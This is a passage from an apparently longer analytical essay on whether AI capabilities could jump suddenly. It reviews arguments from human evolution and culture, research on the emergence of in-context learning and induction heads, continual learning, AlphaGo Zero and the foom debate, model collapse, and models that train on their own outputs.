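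Still, Christiano's argument doesn't require developers to pursue every simple and powerful change continually, which would be a lot to expect. An overlooked change produces a jump only if it is large, stays overlooked for a long time and then arrives all at once. Thousands of people now look for such changes, which makes a long oversight less likely. Ngo himself mentions another reason to expect smooth progress. People can do the parts of a job that an AI cannot, so a system with uneven abilities can still earn money, whereas an animal has to do everything for itself. If Ngo is right, human evolution is still a reason to worry that AI developers may be overlooking important changes, but we can't tell from it how many.

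### Learning that died with the learner

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, accepts that the human rise was sharp and offers an explanation. In most animals, nearly everything a generation learns is lost when it dies, and only a slight change in gene frequencies remains. Humans got around this by teaching one another.

To show how much learning had been going to waste, Pope makes a rough calculation:

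- A brain makes perhaps two updates a second. Over a generation of twenty years, that comes to about 1.2 billion.
- Natural selection makes one update per generation.
- If culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns, it still preserves the equivalent of about 120,000 brain updates.

Culture would therefore accumulate information roughly 100,000 times as fast as natural selection. The preserved share is a guess, but even if culture kept only one part in a million, it would still be about 1,200 times as fast.

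The comparison of brain updates to generations of selection is less secure. Pope assumes that one update accumulates at least as much as one generation, and thinks it probably accumulates more. But selection acts on many genes at once across a whole population, so one generation might accumulate far more than one update. It would have to accumulate about 120,000 times as much to cancel the advantage in his main estimate.

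Pope argues that AI development has no comparable reserve. A developer who copied natural selection would use its compute to train millions of small networks from scratch, then delete them all. Developers instead test settings on small models and then put most of their compute into one large training run. In 2023, Pope doubted that all the tuning for OpenAI's GPT-4 had used as much compute as its final training run. Even if a laboratory used ten times as much compute on experiments as on the final run, the reserve would be a factor of ten, compared with about a billion in Pope's account of evolution.

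Developers do discard some earlier learning when they train a new model from scratch. Pope replies that each leading model uses several times the compute of its predecessor. If the factor is five, all the earlier models together used a quarter as much compute as the new run (a fifth, plus a twenty-fifth, and so on). Recovering all of their training would be like making the new run 25 per cent longer. This reply is weaker if training runs stop growing, since ten equal predecessors would be worth ten runs, but even that gain is tiny compared with the human case. Developers also already recover some of the earlier learning by reusing weights and training on model outputs.

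If Pope is right, human evolution gives no reason either to expect a jump in AI capability or to rule one out. He names two ways AI progress could still become very fast. AIs could contribute to AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time they contribute more than humans do, or they could seek out training data that gives them new abilities. He expects both to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, because neither would suddenly start a process several orders of magnitude faster than anything before it.

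### Whether the channel was ever closed

Pope's explanation requires that animals before us passed on almost nothing they had learned. Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI safety, considers this somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals have many ways to influence the next generation besides genes, including teaching, imitation, chemical signals, inherited microbes and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. Kulveit also points to mirror neurons, cells that fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another do the same. They make up about 10 per cent of the neurons in certain regions of the monkey brain, which would be a large share to devote to imitation. He asks why animals had not already evolved to pass on more of what they learned, if doing so was so valuable and they had the means.

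Most of these channels carry little general knowledge. A young beaver inherits a dam, but no means of designing a better one. Monkeys have mirror neurons but are rather poor imitators. Chimpanzees, however, do have some culture. In *Cultural Evolution in Chimpanzees and Humans*, Henrich and Tennie treat both species within one theory of how genes and culture evolve together. The psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues reported in 2007 that chimpanzees did about as well as two-and-a-half-year-old children on tests about the physical world, but much worse on tests of social skills, such as learning from a demonstration. This fits Pope's view that learning from others was the decisive difference. But it also suggests that the channel was narrow and gradually widened, whereas his calculation treats it as closed and then open.

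Kulveit suggests that culture became a second evolutionary process, with ideas in place of genes. An idea dies out if each holder passes it on to an average of 0.9 others, with 1,000 holders becoming about 120 after twenty rounds. If each holder passes it on to 1.1 others, the 1,000 become about 6,700 over the same period. Once ideas could spread in this way, cultural evolution could produce the use of fire, trade and symbolic language much faster than genetic evolution could.

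In that case, our ancestors may have lacked a particular discovery, and more capacity to transmit information would not have helped without it. Kulveit imagines a world in which exactly repeating a certain string of 128 bits gives an ancestor a spell that improves fitness by 50 per cent. Animals could be capable of copying 128 bits for millions of years before one of them stumbled on the spell. The same could happen in AI if some short piece of code or way of organising models had a similar effect. Kulveit says we understand the human case too poorly to rule this out, though he doesn't claim it will happen. Pope's conclusion depends on our understanding the human case well.

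Henrich's account, in which genes and culture evolved together over a million years, fits poorly with explanations based on a single discovery or the sudden release of a resource. It suggests a loop in which more culture favoured better cultural learners, who then produced more culture.

### Whether AI still has its culture ahead of it

Zvi Mowshowitz accepts much of Pope's account of human history but denies that it sets AI apart. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), he argues that AIs doing AI research would be like humans working out how to train other humans, and that AIs seeking out training data would be like adults preparing lessons for their children. Pope attributes the human rise to these same mechanisms. If an AI could do a human researcher's job at machine speed and in many copies, Mowshowitz expects development to speed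 up by orders of magnitude. He accepts that AI would take over some roles before others, but thinks the whole change would take years at most, whereas industrial civilisation lasted centuries and agricultural civilisation millennia.

The mechanisms are alike, but their starting points differ. On Pope's account, culture was so explosive because almost nothing had accumulated before it. AI research already accumulates in papers, code and trained models, and AIs doing research would be joining a process that works. If they made it ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year. That would be an enormous speed-up, but 10,000 times smaller than the one in Pope's calculation.

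Yudkowsky considered the objection from culture ten years before Pope raised it. He accepted that learning to pool knowledge might be a threshold that a species crosses only once, but doubted that humans were already 99 per cent of the way across. They might be only 10 per cent of the way, or 0.03 per cent. AIs might be able to copy a complete skill from one mind to another, or duplicate an Einstein a thousand times, which people cannot do. He acknowledged that going from no pooling to 1 per cent might multiply a civilisation's returns by more than going from 1 per cent to 99, but asked why, in that case, the printing press seemed to bring larger gains than writing or speech had. He thought growth records alone could hardly settle the matter.

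Developers can already copy a skilled model perfectly, so that advantage is part of the current trend. Combining what many running copies learn is harder. Kulveit gives the example of teaching GPT-4 something new, then opening a fresh conversation and finding that the lesson is gone. This loss looks more like what happens to an animal's learning when it dies than like anything in Pope's description of training. If a company used ten times as much compute to run a model as to train it, and learned to turn all that use into lasting knowledge as efficiently as training does, it would gain the equivalent of ten more training runs. That could produce a noticeable jump, though nothing close to a factor of a billion.

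Byrnes would object to measuring knowledge by quantities of compute or data. He argues that scientific progress requires people to generate and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Pope's account covers only the sharing. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper can learn more mathematics without new data, because they can tell whether an idea makes sense. Byrnes judged that the models publicly available in early 2025 could not do all of this to any significant degree, because they did not permanently retain what they worked out in use. AI systems have since proved long-standing conjectures in mathematics. But computers can check proofs, and his argument relies more on subjects such as law, strategy and philosophy, which have no comparable way to check answers.

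Byrnes agrees with Pope that natural selection is a poor model of AI development, and offers a different story. An imaginary designer called Ev creates humans 100,000 years ago, leaves them alone, and returns to find ice cream, contraception and video games. Nobody has altered her design, but humans have kept learning and have changed their own circumstances beyond anything she tested. This story doesn't depend on a lucky mutation or a sudden release of wasted learning, so neither Christiano's objection nor Pope's applies to it. It implies a long climb in capability that begins once AIs can generate, select and accumulate ideas by themselves. Byrnes thinks a single training run might make that climb possible, but he would bet on a more gradual transition of perhaps a couple of years.

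### How much one case can show

Mowshowitz also defends using evolution as evidence in general. He argues that if our ancestors had needed millions of years of steady gains to build a civilisation, people would rightly count this against a sharp turn in AI, so what did happen must count at least a little in favour of one. Pope replied below the essay that the human rise supports a general tendency towards sharp turns only if it would have been less likely without that tendency. He thought it was close to certain either way, because culture unlocked about nine orders of magnitude of extra learning.

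The disagreement comes down to one number. Let *p* be the probability that humans would have risen sharply even if no general tendency exists. If the tendency would have made the rise certain, seeing the rise multiplies the odds in favour of the tendency by 1/*p*. Someone who gave the tendency a 20 per cent chance beforehand should then believe the following:

| *p* | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a general tendency |
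|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 83% |

Pope is at the top of the table. Mowshowitz is right that anything less than certainty leaves some evidence, but at 0.9 there is very little. Christiano made a similar point in 2018, writing that the prior probability of his story about selection limits how much we can learn about intelligence from the human case. Yudkowsky replied that theories that explain away the few contradictory cases often have low prior probabilities. That view would put him nearer the bottom of the table.

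Kulveit's doubts lead to an intermediate figure. If there is an even chance that Pope has the history right, so that *p* is 1, and *p* is otherwise 0.05, then the average is 0.525 and the probability of a general tendency rises from 20 to 32 per cent. Experiments on AI systems could easily change this probability by more than that, in either direction.

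## Whether the ability to learn appears suddenly during training

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to human evolution, a comparison that requires a trained network to keep learning on its own. Some networks can do this, and researchers have seen the ability appear during training, sometimes within a small fraction of a run. Whether this makes a jump in the capability of the best available AI more likely depends on what earlier and smaller models could already do.

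### Learning without changing the weights

A running network produces activations, temporary numbers that pass between its layers. If some activations carry over from one step to the next, they can serve as memory. Training can then shape the weights so that the network uses this memory to learn.

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, did this with reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes rewarded actions more likely. In one test, the network played slot machines, each with its own unknown probability of paying out. A good player has to try enough machines to find a generous one without wasting too many pulls on the others. With ten machines and 100 pulls, training went as follows:

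1. A program creates ten machines with random payout probabilities.
2. The network picks a machine. Its choice and the reward become part of its input for the next pull.
3. The memory persists for all 100 pulls, while the weights stay fixed.
4. The program wipes the memory and creates ten new machines.
5. After many such trials, a standard training algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward per trial.

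Because the best machine differs from trial to trial, the weights have to encode a method for finding it rather than a memorised answer. Weight training is the outer loop here, whereas it was the inner loop for the digit reader. The inner loop now runs entirely in the network's memory.

The trained network earned an average of 83.5 rewards per trial, compared with 49.9 for random play and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method mathematicians devised for such problems. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network earned only 438.9, while the Gittins index earned 463.7. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, it performed as well as the index. The network could therefore implement a better learning method than the outer loop had found. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces a line of research from this work to DeepMind's Adaptive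 Agent, which adapts to unfamiliar tasks in simulated worlds.

Large language models acquire a similar ability, although their basic training only rewards predicting text. Given the prompt "otter 5, lynx 4, badger 6, weasel", a model can work out that each number is the count of letters in the name before it and continue with 6. This is called in-context learning. The model's weights do not change, so what it learned does not carry over to the next conversation.

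Part of the mechanism is well understood. Transformers contain attention heads, components that bring information from earlier in the text to the current position. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches another "Mrs". One head has already marked each word with the word before it, so "Dursley" is marked "after Mrs". A second head, called an induction head, finds that mark and makes "Dursley" a more likely continuation. An induction head works for any pair of words, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

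### When induction heads form

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much better each predicted the 500th token (a word or part of a word) of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training. (An advantage of 0.4 nats means that the right token gets about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early in it.) Induction heads formed in the same window, which for large models was perhaps the first 1 to 2 per cent of training. The advantage then stayed at about 0.4 nats and was much the same in models of different sizes.

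An induction head normally needs two layers. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that one layer was enough, one-layer models also learned in context. Removing the induction heads from small models made only of attention layers eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. For large models the evidence was only correlational, sometimes based on as few as 15 snapshots of a training run. A constant score could also hide later changes, because the models kept improving at the 50th fragment too.

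Later work made the timing predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted this formula for the number of fragments a model reads before the heads start to form:

N ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

B is the number of texts per weight update, and C is the length of each text in fragments. The heads should appear after about 46 million fragments when B is 16 and C is 1,024, and after about 820 million when B is 1,024 and C is 2,048. The predictions correlated with the observed values at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference. The share of texts with repeated word pairs affected how steep the rise was but not when it began, so the abruptness depends partly on the training data.

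Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found in a minimal artificial task that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the text length. In the natural text that Aoyama and colleagues used, the heads emerged after fewer updates when the texts were longer. The results need not conflict, since a longer natural text also gives the network more material and more repetitions per update.

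The change is also less of a single event than it first seemed. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined three models with about a billion active weights each. About two-thirds of the final induction heads had appeared within the first 0.3 to 2 per cent of training. But many other early induction heads later stopped acting as induction heads, and new ones formed. Of all the heads that were induction heads either early in training or at the end, only about a third were induction heads at both points.

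Xu also tracked heads that attend mainly to the first token of a text. In one model, the share of these heads jumped from 7 to 70 per cent between consecutive snapshots, while in the other two it rose gradually. The model trained on 147 billion tokens between those two snapshots, so this increase may also have been gradual.

Harder kinds of in-context learning appear much later in training than copying. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) compares training snapshots of two versions of OLMo-2, an open language model. Both versions could copy a repeated label from the earliest snapshot. The smaller version, with a billion weights, learned to withhold a label when none had been repeated, but only after somewhere between 315 and 839 billion fragments of training text. It never learned to retrieve the right label based on the class of item that the label went with. The version with 7 billion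 weights could do this with 67 per cent accuracy by 630 billion fragments.

*From Copying to Composition* (2026) reports that, on another test that goes beyond copying, the larger version ranked the right answer first on 53 per cent of prompts after training on 3.9 trillion fragments. Another 5 billion fragments, from a different mixture of data, raised this to 64 per cent, and the released model reached 69 per cent. The first gain took only about an eighth of a per cent more training, but it is unclear how much of it came from the new mixture.

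### From memorising to learning

A network that does well on many tasks may have memorised them or may have learned how to learn. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, separated the two by making thousands of tasks out of one set of handwritten digits. Each task scrambled the images in its own way and shuffled the labels, so that a 3 might count as a 7. The network saw up to 99 labelled examples from a task and had to label the next image. Its behaviour depended on how many tasks it had trained on:

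| Behaviour | Improves with examples on training tasks | Improves with examples on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Memorises the tasks | No | No |
| Identifies which task it is in | Yes | No |
| Learns in general | Yes | Yes |

General learning required at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network. A network trained only on digits then labelled 62 per cent of clothing pictures correctly after 99 examples, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

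The transition from memorising to general learning could be very sharp. When Kirsch and colleagues repeated training with about 6,000 tasks, changing only the random starting point, almost every run produced either a memoriser or a general learner. Within a run, progress could also stall for about 35,000 steps before errors suddenly fell. The transition between the two outcomes was much smoother when the models were trained on pictures of clothing.

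*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) used a problem for which the best possible answers can be calculated. Each task was a list of eight hidden numbers that determined how inputs turned into outputs, with some noise added. The network saw up to 16 examples at a time. A perfect memoriser would compare these examples with every list from training, while a general learner would use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any list.

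With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the memoriser. As the number of tasks grew, its performance on new tasks moved smoothly towards that of ridge regression, and matched it at about 33,000. The effect of more training, however, changed sharply at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Extra examples of the same tasks made the network more of a memoriser below the threshold and more of a general learner above it. Raventós and colleagues infer that the smooth curve would become a true step only with unlimited examples per task.

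Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, confirmed the transition using a measure of diversity other than the number of tasks. But general learning can fade. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that networks trained on moderately diverse tasks come close to the general method early on, then memorise their training tasks and get worse at new ones. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds that the share of memorised tasks rises along an S-shaped curve during training. The fading can sometimes be prevented. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a change to the training data that makes in-context learning persist.

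*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes large language models that similarly switch back and forth during training between memorised patterns and in-context learning. One model with 32 billion weights generalised consistently better after 4.5 trillion tokens than after 4.9 trillion. A striking result from a single checkpoint is therefore weak evidence of a lasting change.

### What reaches the outside world

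Suppose a laboratory trains a model for 60 days and then releases it. If the induction heads form in the first 2 per cent of training, they form within 29 hours, but the public sees only the finished model. The laboratory's previous model went through the same change early in its training. Both released models can learn in context, so the change causes no jump between them.

A sharp change within a training run appears to the public as a jump in capability only if no earlier or smaller model already had much of the ability. In-context learning does not meet this condition, because, as Olsson and colleagues note, researchers had already seen it in GPT-2 before GPT-3 made it widely known.

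Abilities that arrive late in training, or only in larger models, are more likely to cause surprises. A laboratory that went straight from the small OLMo-2 to the large one would have seen retrieval by class appear between two releases. But the small model could already copy labels and withhold them, and the large one was still wrong a third of the time. The laboratory would have seen a noticeable improvement on one kind of task, with no sign of a leap in general ability.

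The long stall in the experiments by Kirsch and colleagues is more worrying. A laboratory that stopped training after 30,000 steps would have had little sign of what a rival would find at 35,000. But the stall disappeared when part of each batch used one fixed labelling, which gave the network something easy to memorise first. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that language and many other natural kinds of data contain such easy starting points. If so, their sharpest transitions came from tasks that lacked these intermediate steps. Stalls could return if developers train AI on tasks that are all equally hard.

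### Byrnes's new kind of learner

None of these experiments rules out a jump from a different kind of learner. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that language models will never reach superintelligence, by which he means figuring things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects it to come from an undiscovered learning algorithm that resembles the brain's.

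Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random and whose design has to fit in a rather small genome. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets, and they learn new jobs without anyone redesigning them. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple core of intelligence exists, and that developers of language models are making up for its absence with enormous amounts of computing power and research.

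The new learner would not follow the trends for language models, because different algorithms turn compute into performance at different rates. Byrnes points out that transformers and an older design, the LSTM, already differ in this way, and he expects a much bigger difference between language models and the new learner. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a system to human level, with a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022.

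He also thinks that once the new learner does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of further research, or at most a year's work for a team of thirty. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, in which the same progress takes millions of person-years. He estimates that going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence will take two years or less, and does not rule out that it could happen within a single training run.

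Language models became useful quickly because they imitate human text. An AI that doesn't imitate would have to work its way up to human understanding, much as AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. Byrnes thinks getting there is most of the work, and that a system able to do it could go further with little extra research. Before reaching that level, it would attract little notice, because language models would do everything better.

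This jump would not require recursive self-improvement. Byrnes thinks that the critical part will already be over by the time an AI can do excellent AI research, and that such research would only shorten the final stage.

### Would a weaker version come first?

Byrnes answers the objection that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm by arguing that good ideas can take a long time to find. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but points out that wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin could have come earlier than they did. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that carries a million-dollar prize and had remained unproven for more than 160 years when he wrote.

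However, progress in mathematics counts against another part of Byrnes's case. He wrote that imitation naturally limits language models to existing human knowledge, and that they would remain research aids comparable to search engines. AI systems have since gone beyond that limit by proving long-standing conjectures.

Another objection is that an inefficient version of the new learner should work on a large cluster before an efficient one works on a gaming card. A laboratory with 100,000 such cards could run a version that needs 100,000 times as much compute. If researchers made the algorithm ten times as efficient each year, this version would arrive five years before the one that needs a single card. Developers could also combine the inefficient version with language models to get useful results sooner. Byrnes expects the new learner to run well on many chips at once, which strengthens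 the objection.

Byrnes considers a related reply in Christiano's style, that advantages such as speed and copying could make up for a weak algorithm before it reaches human level. He answers that progress can be slow only if something limits it, and he can't see what would. One possible limit is the algorithm's efficiency, since finding many separate improvements takes time. Natural selection must have built the brain out of parts that were useful when they appeared, so a partial copy might be useful too. But engineers need not add the parts in the same order, and their copy may not work until the last part is in place, as with a steam engine copied piece by piece.

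Go offers some support to both sides. In about 25 hours of training, one version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, went from roughly the level of a strong human player to beyond the best. But computers had been improving at Go for decades, and the original AlphaGo, which began by imitating human games, had beaten one of the world's best players the year before AlphaGo Zero appeared. The best publicly known level of play therefore rose much less than AlphaGo Zero's own level did during that run. For the jump to be as large as Byrnes expects, language models would have to remain much further below human level than AlphaGo was.

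The new learner may also be more like current systems than Byrnes expects. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) lists the main discoveries behind current chatbots, from neural networks in the 1950s to step-by-step reasoning in 2024, and considers how many of them AGI would build on. It predicts that AGI will share neural networks, and probably deep learning, with language models. Existing trends would then be a better guide than Byrnes allows, though a learner similar to current systems might also be easier to discover.

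### Learning that lasts

Much of the disagreement is about continual learning, which is learning that continues during use and is retained afterwards. Language models can learn during use within a single prompt. Methods such as STaR, which train a model on its own useful attempts, can provide some of the retention.

Kirsch and colleagues found that the size of the memory available during use was a better predictor of how well different architectures learned than the number of weights. Developers can enlarge this memory step by step. If an AI agent picks up ten useful lessons a day and has room for 200, its memory fills up after 20 days. With twice the memory, it can keep learning for 40. If developers kept enlarging the memory, the time an agent could keep learning on the job would grow from weeks to months, and the ability to learn would not appear suddenly in any one model.

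But more memory may not be enough. The network that Duan and colleagues trained fell behind human-designed methods in its longest and hardest trials, where it had the most to learn. The networks in the digit experiments learned from about 100 examples, whereas ordinary training can use millions. Continuing to update the weights is also risky, as with the model that generalised worse after training on another 400 billion fragments. None of these systems kept improving indefinitely from its own experience.

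Such improvement is easiest where a program can check the results, as in board games and formal proofs. If developers extend it to other subjects one at a time, continual learning will arrive gradually. Byrnes instead expects one algorithm to handle all subjects, and to look unimpressive until shortly before it can. He argues, therefore, that work on making the algorithm safe has to start while the algorithm still seems irrelevant.

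## Training on a predecessor's outputs

A model can improve without any new human examples if it trains on selected pieces of its own work. STaR does this with written reasoning, and many other systems follow the same cycle:

1. The current model produces moves in a game, answers to problems, or text.
2. A search finds something better than the model's first attempt, or a checker discards the attempts that fail.
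3. The successor, often the same network with adjusted weights, trains on the result.

In self-play, a model learns by competing against itself, and in expert iteration, a network repeatedly learns to imitate the results of its own search. Self-play goes back at least to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s that *SPADE* (2026) includes in its history of the method.

How far the cycle can go depends mostly on how answers are selected for training. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in 60 per cent of its attempts. If it makes 101 attempts, the right answer wins a majority vote about 98 per cent of the time, even if all the wrong attempts agree. Training on the winning answer therefore makes the model more reliable. But suppose that on a harder problem the model gives the right answer in 1 per cent of attempts and the same wrong answer in the rest. The wrong answer then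 wins the vote, and training on it makes the model wrong every time. Using a program that can check answers works much better than voting here, because 100 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of including a right answer for the successor to learn from.

Voting among a model's answers adds no outside information, so the gains end when the answers all agree. A checker adds new information each time it accepts or rejects an answer. Search needs only the rules of the game or subject, and uses computing time to work out consequences that the network has not yet learned.

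### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from the rules alone. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started with random weights and repeated this cycle:

1. The network looks at a position, gives each move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A search runs 1,600 simulations from that position, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far. The number of visits to each move gives a new set of probabilities, usually much better than the network's own.
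3. The program plays against itself in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training moves the network's probabilities closer to those from the search, and its estimates closer to the actual results.

The improved network then makes the next search stronger. After training, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. As long as search improves the network's play, the network may have more to learn from it. Game results reveal errors in the network's estimates, and the next round of training corrects them.

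AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol and had taken several months to train. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A second run, with a larger network, lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. Silver and colleagues report that learning "progressed smoothly" throughout the first run. Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that each iteration improved the system by a small amount.

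The successive versions of AlphaGo show how quickly the best program improved:

| Version | Match or publication | Elo rating | Gain per month since the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 119 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 112 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 36 |

By this record, progress was slower with AlphaGo Zero than before, so it was not a jump. The first AlphaGo, known as AlphaGo Fan, is a better candidate for one. Silver and Hassabis put the earlier program Crazy Stone at an Elo rating of about 1,900, some 1,200 points below AlphaGo Fan, though AlphaGo Fan also had the advantage of running on 176 graphics chips.

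### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of it

Yudkowsky had debated with the economist Robin Hanson whether one small AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, which they called "foom". In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. As he understood it, Hanson expected AI to depend on accumulated knowledge and on components from many specialised companies, which would keep any one laboratory from pulling far ahead. But AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, and it still played better than its predecessors and had a simpler design. In two years, computers had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. Yudkowsky had argued for fast progress mostly on the grounds that AI would improve its own design, but Go programs progressed this fast without doing so.

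Hanson replied that the real issue was whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He counted AlphaGo Zero among the many simple tools that far surpass people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists. He thought most problems require complicated combinations of such tools, so a single new one would not put its inventors far ahead.

Hanson had reason to be cautious about generalising from Go, where the winner can be determined exactly from the rules with almost no computation. His expectation that broad ability would require many specialised parts looks less plausible now that a single language model can write software, hold a conversation and prove theorems.

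The evidence for sudden jumps is more modest. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network's structure each added about 600 Elo points, or about five months of progress at the 2016 pace. People made both changes, and neither came from self-play.

### Generations that learn from the last one

AlphaGo Zero's training adjusted one network continuously. Some other experiments, now mainly of historical interest, separated the generations more clearly. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with a vast number of automatically generated games, where DeepMind trained successive generations of agents. Each generation learned from rewards and from distillation, which here meant imitating the outputs of the previous generation's best agent. The resulting agents failed completely on only a small percentage of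 the test games, although no human had shown them how to play.

In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked whether a sequence of agents could outperform a single agent given the same total experience. For example, five agents trained one after another for a million steps each would be compared with one agent trained for five million. Each new agent could watch the best agent of the previous generation, constantly at first but not at all by its last trial. The new agent was rewarded only for its own performance, so it was free to imitate or explore. Exploration was necessary for each generation to improve on the last.

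The tasks were memorising a sequence of digits, visiting goals in a hidden order, and finding a short route between cities. The generations did better than the single agent on all three. Cook and colleagues found this accumulation in two kinds of agent. The first kind had fixed weights and learned in memory, like the slot-machine players of Duan and colleagues. The second kind started from random weights in every generation. This is a small version of the cultural accumulation that Pope and Henrich consider so important in human history. However, every generation also received fresh rewards from its environment.

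Training on a predecessor's outputs brings only brief gains without new information from outside. In repeated self-distillation, each model trains on the exact predictions of the one before. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2020 mathematical analysis of this process by Hossein Mobahi and colleagues. The first rounds help because each successor reproduces less of the random noise in the original data, but later rounds remove the real pattern too. If each round preserves 90 per cent of the pattern and half of the noise, three rounds leave 73 per cent of the pattern and 12.5 per cent of the noise, which is probably an improvement. Thirty rounds leave only 4 per cent of the pattern.

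### Model collapse

Training on unfiltered outputs can do even more damage if the outputs are random samples. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which one generation's outputs pollute the next one's training data. Rare things disappear first. If one word in 1,000 of the original text is "otter", a random sample of 500 words has a 61 per cent chance of not including it, and a model that learns only from that sample cannot recover the word. Later, the outputs become increasingly alike.

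The variance, a measure of how spread out the outputs are, can shrink towards zero even if each generation's estimate of it is right on average. Suppose each estimate is equally likely to be 50 per cent too high or 50 per cent too low. Because each generation starts from the previous estimate, one high and one low estimate leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the original variance. Ten high and ten low estimates leave less than 6 per cent of it.

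Shumailov and colleagues prove that if each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous curve, the variance must eventually vanish. With ten samples per generation, the variance typically falls to a tenth of its original value within about 20 generations, while with 1,000 samples it takes about 2,300 generations.

They also tested a language model with 125 million weights. Training on real articles reduced its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 115 to 34. The model then wrote an artificial data set of the same size for its successor, which did the same for the next. Later generations lost some of the improvement and began to write things the original model would never have produced. When each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data, the loss was minor.

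Gerstgrasser and colleagues object that most such studies throw away the old data in every generation, whereas in practice data accumulate. They trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories (which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written). Replacing the stories with each model's own output made the next model worse. Adding the output to the earlier stories kept the error the same or reduced it. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they could calculate the error exactly. If the first model's error is *c*, the error of the *n*th model is:

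- *c* × *n* if new data replace the old
- *c* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) if data accumulate

The second sum never exceeds 1.645. After 100 generations, the squared error is 100 times the original in the first case and 1.63 times in the second. It grows less in the second case because the *n*th batch makes up only 1/*n* of the accumulated data, so its noise adds only 1/*n*² as much to the squared error.

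Keeping the original data does not always prevent losses. In an experiment with face images, error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and suggests that each generation may need fresh real data. Part of this disagreement is over the definition of collapse, since Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in their mathematical analysis, count error as collapse only if it grows without limit.

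AI companies can keep their old data and filter what they add, so model collapse is unlikely to stop progress by itself. But avoiding collapse doesn't make models improve. In the regression example, the hundredth model is still 63 per cent worse than the first, even when all the original data is kept. A successor needs some other source of information to do better than its predecessor.

### Language models that write their own problems

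In several systems from 2025 and 2026, language models both write and solve problems. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes R-Zero, which trains two copies of one model. The Challenger learns to write problems at the limit of the Solver's ability, and the Solver learns to solve them. Humans supply no problems or answers, and the Solver's most common answer to each problem counts as correct.

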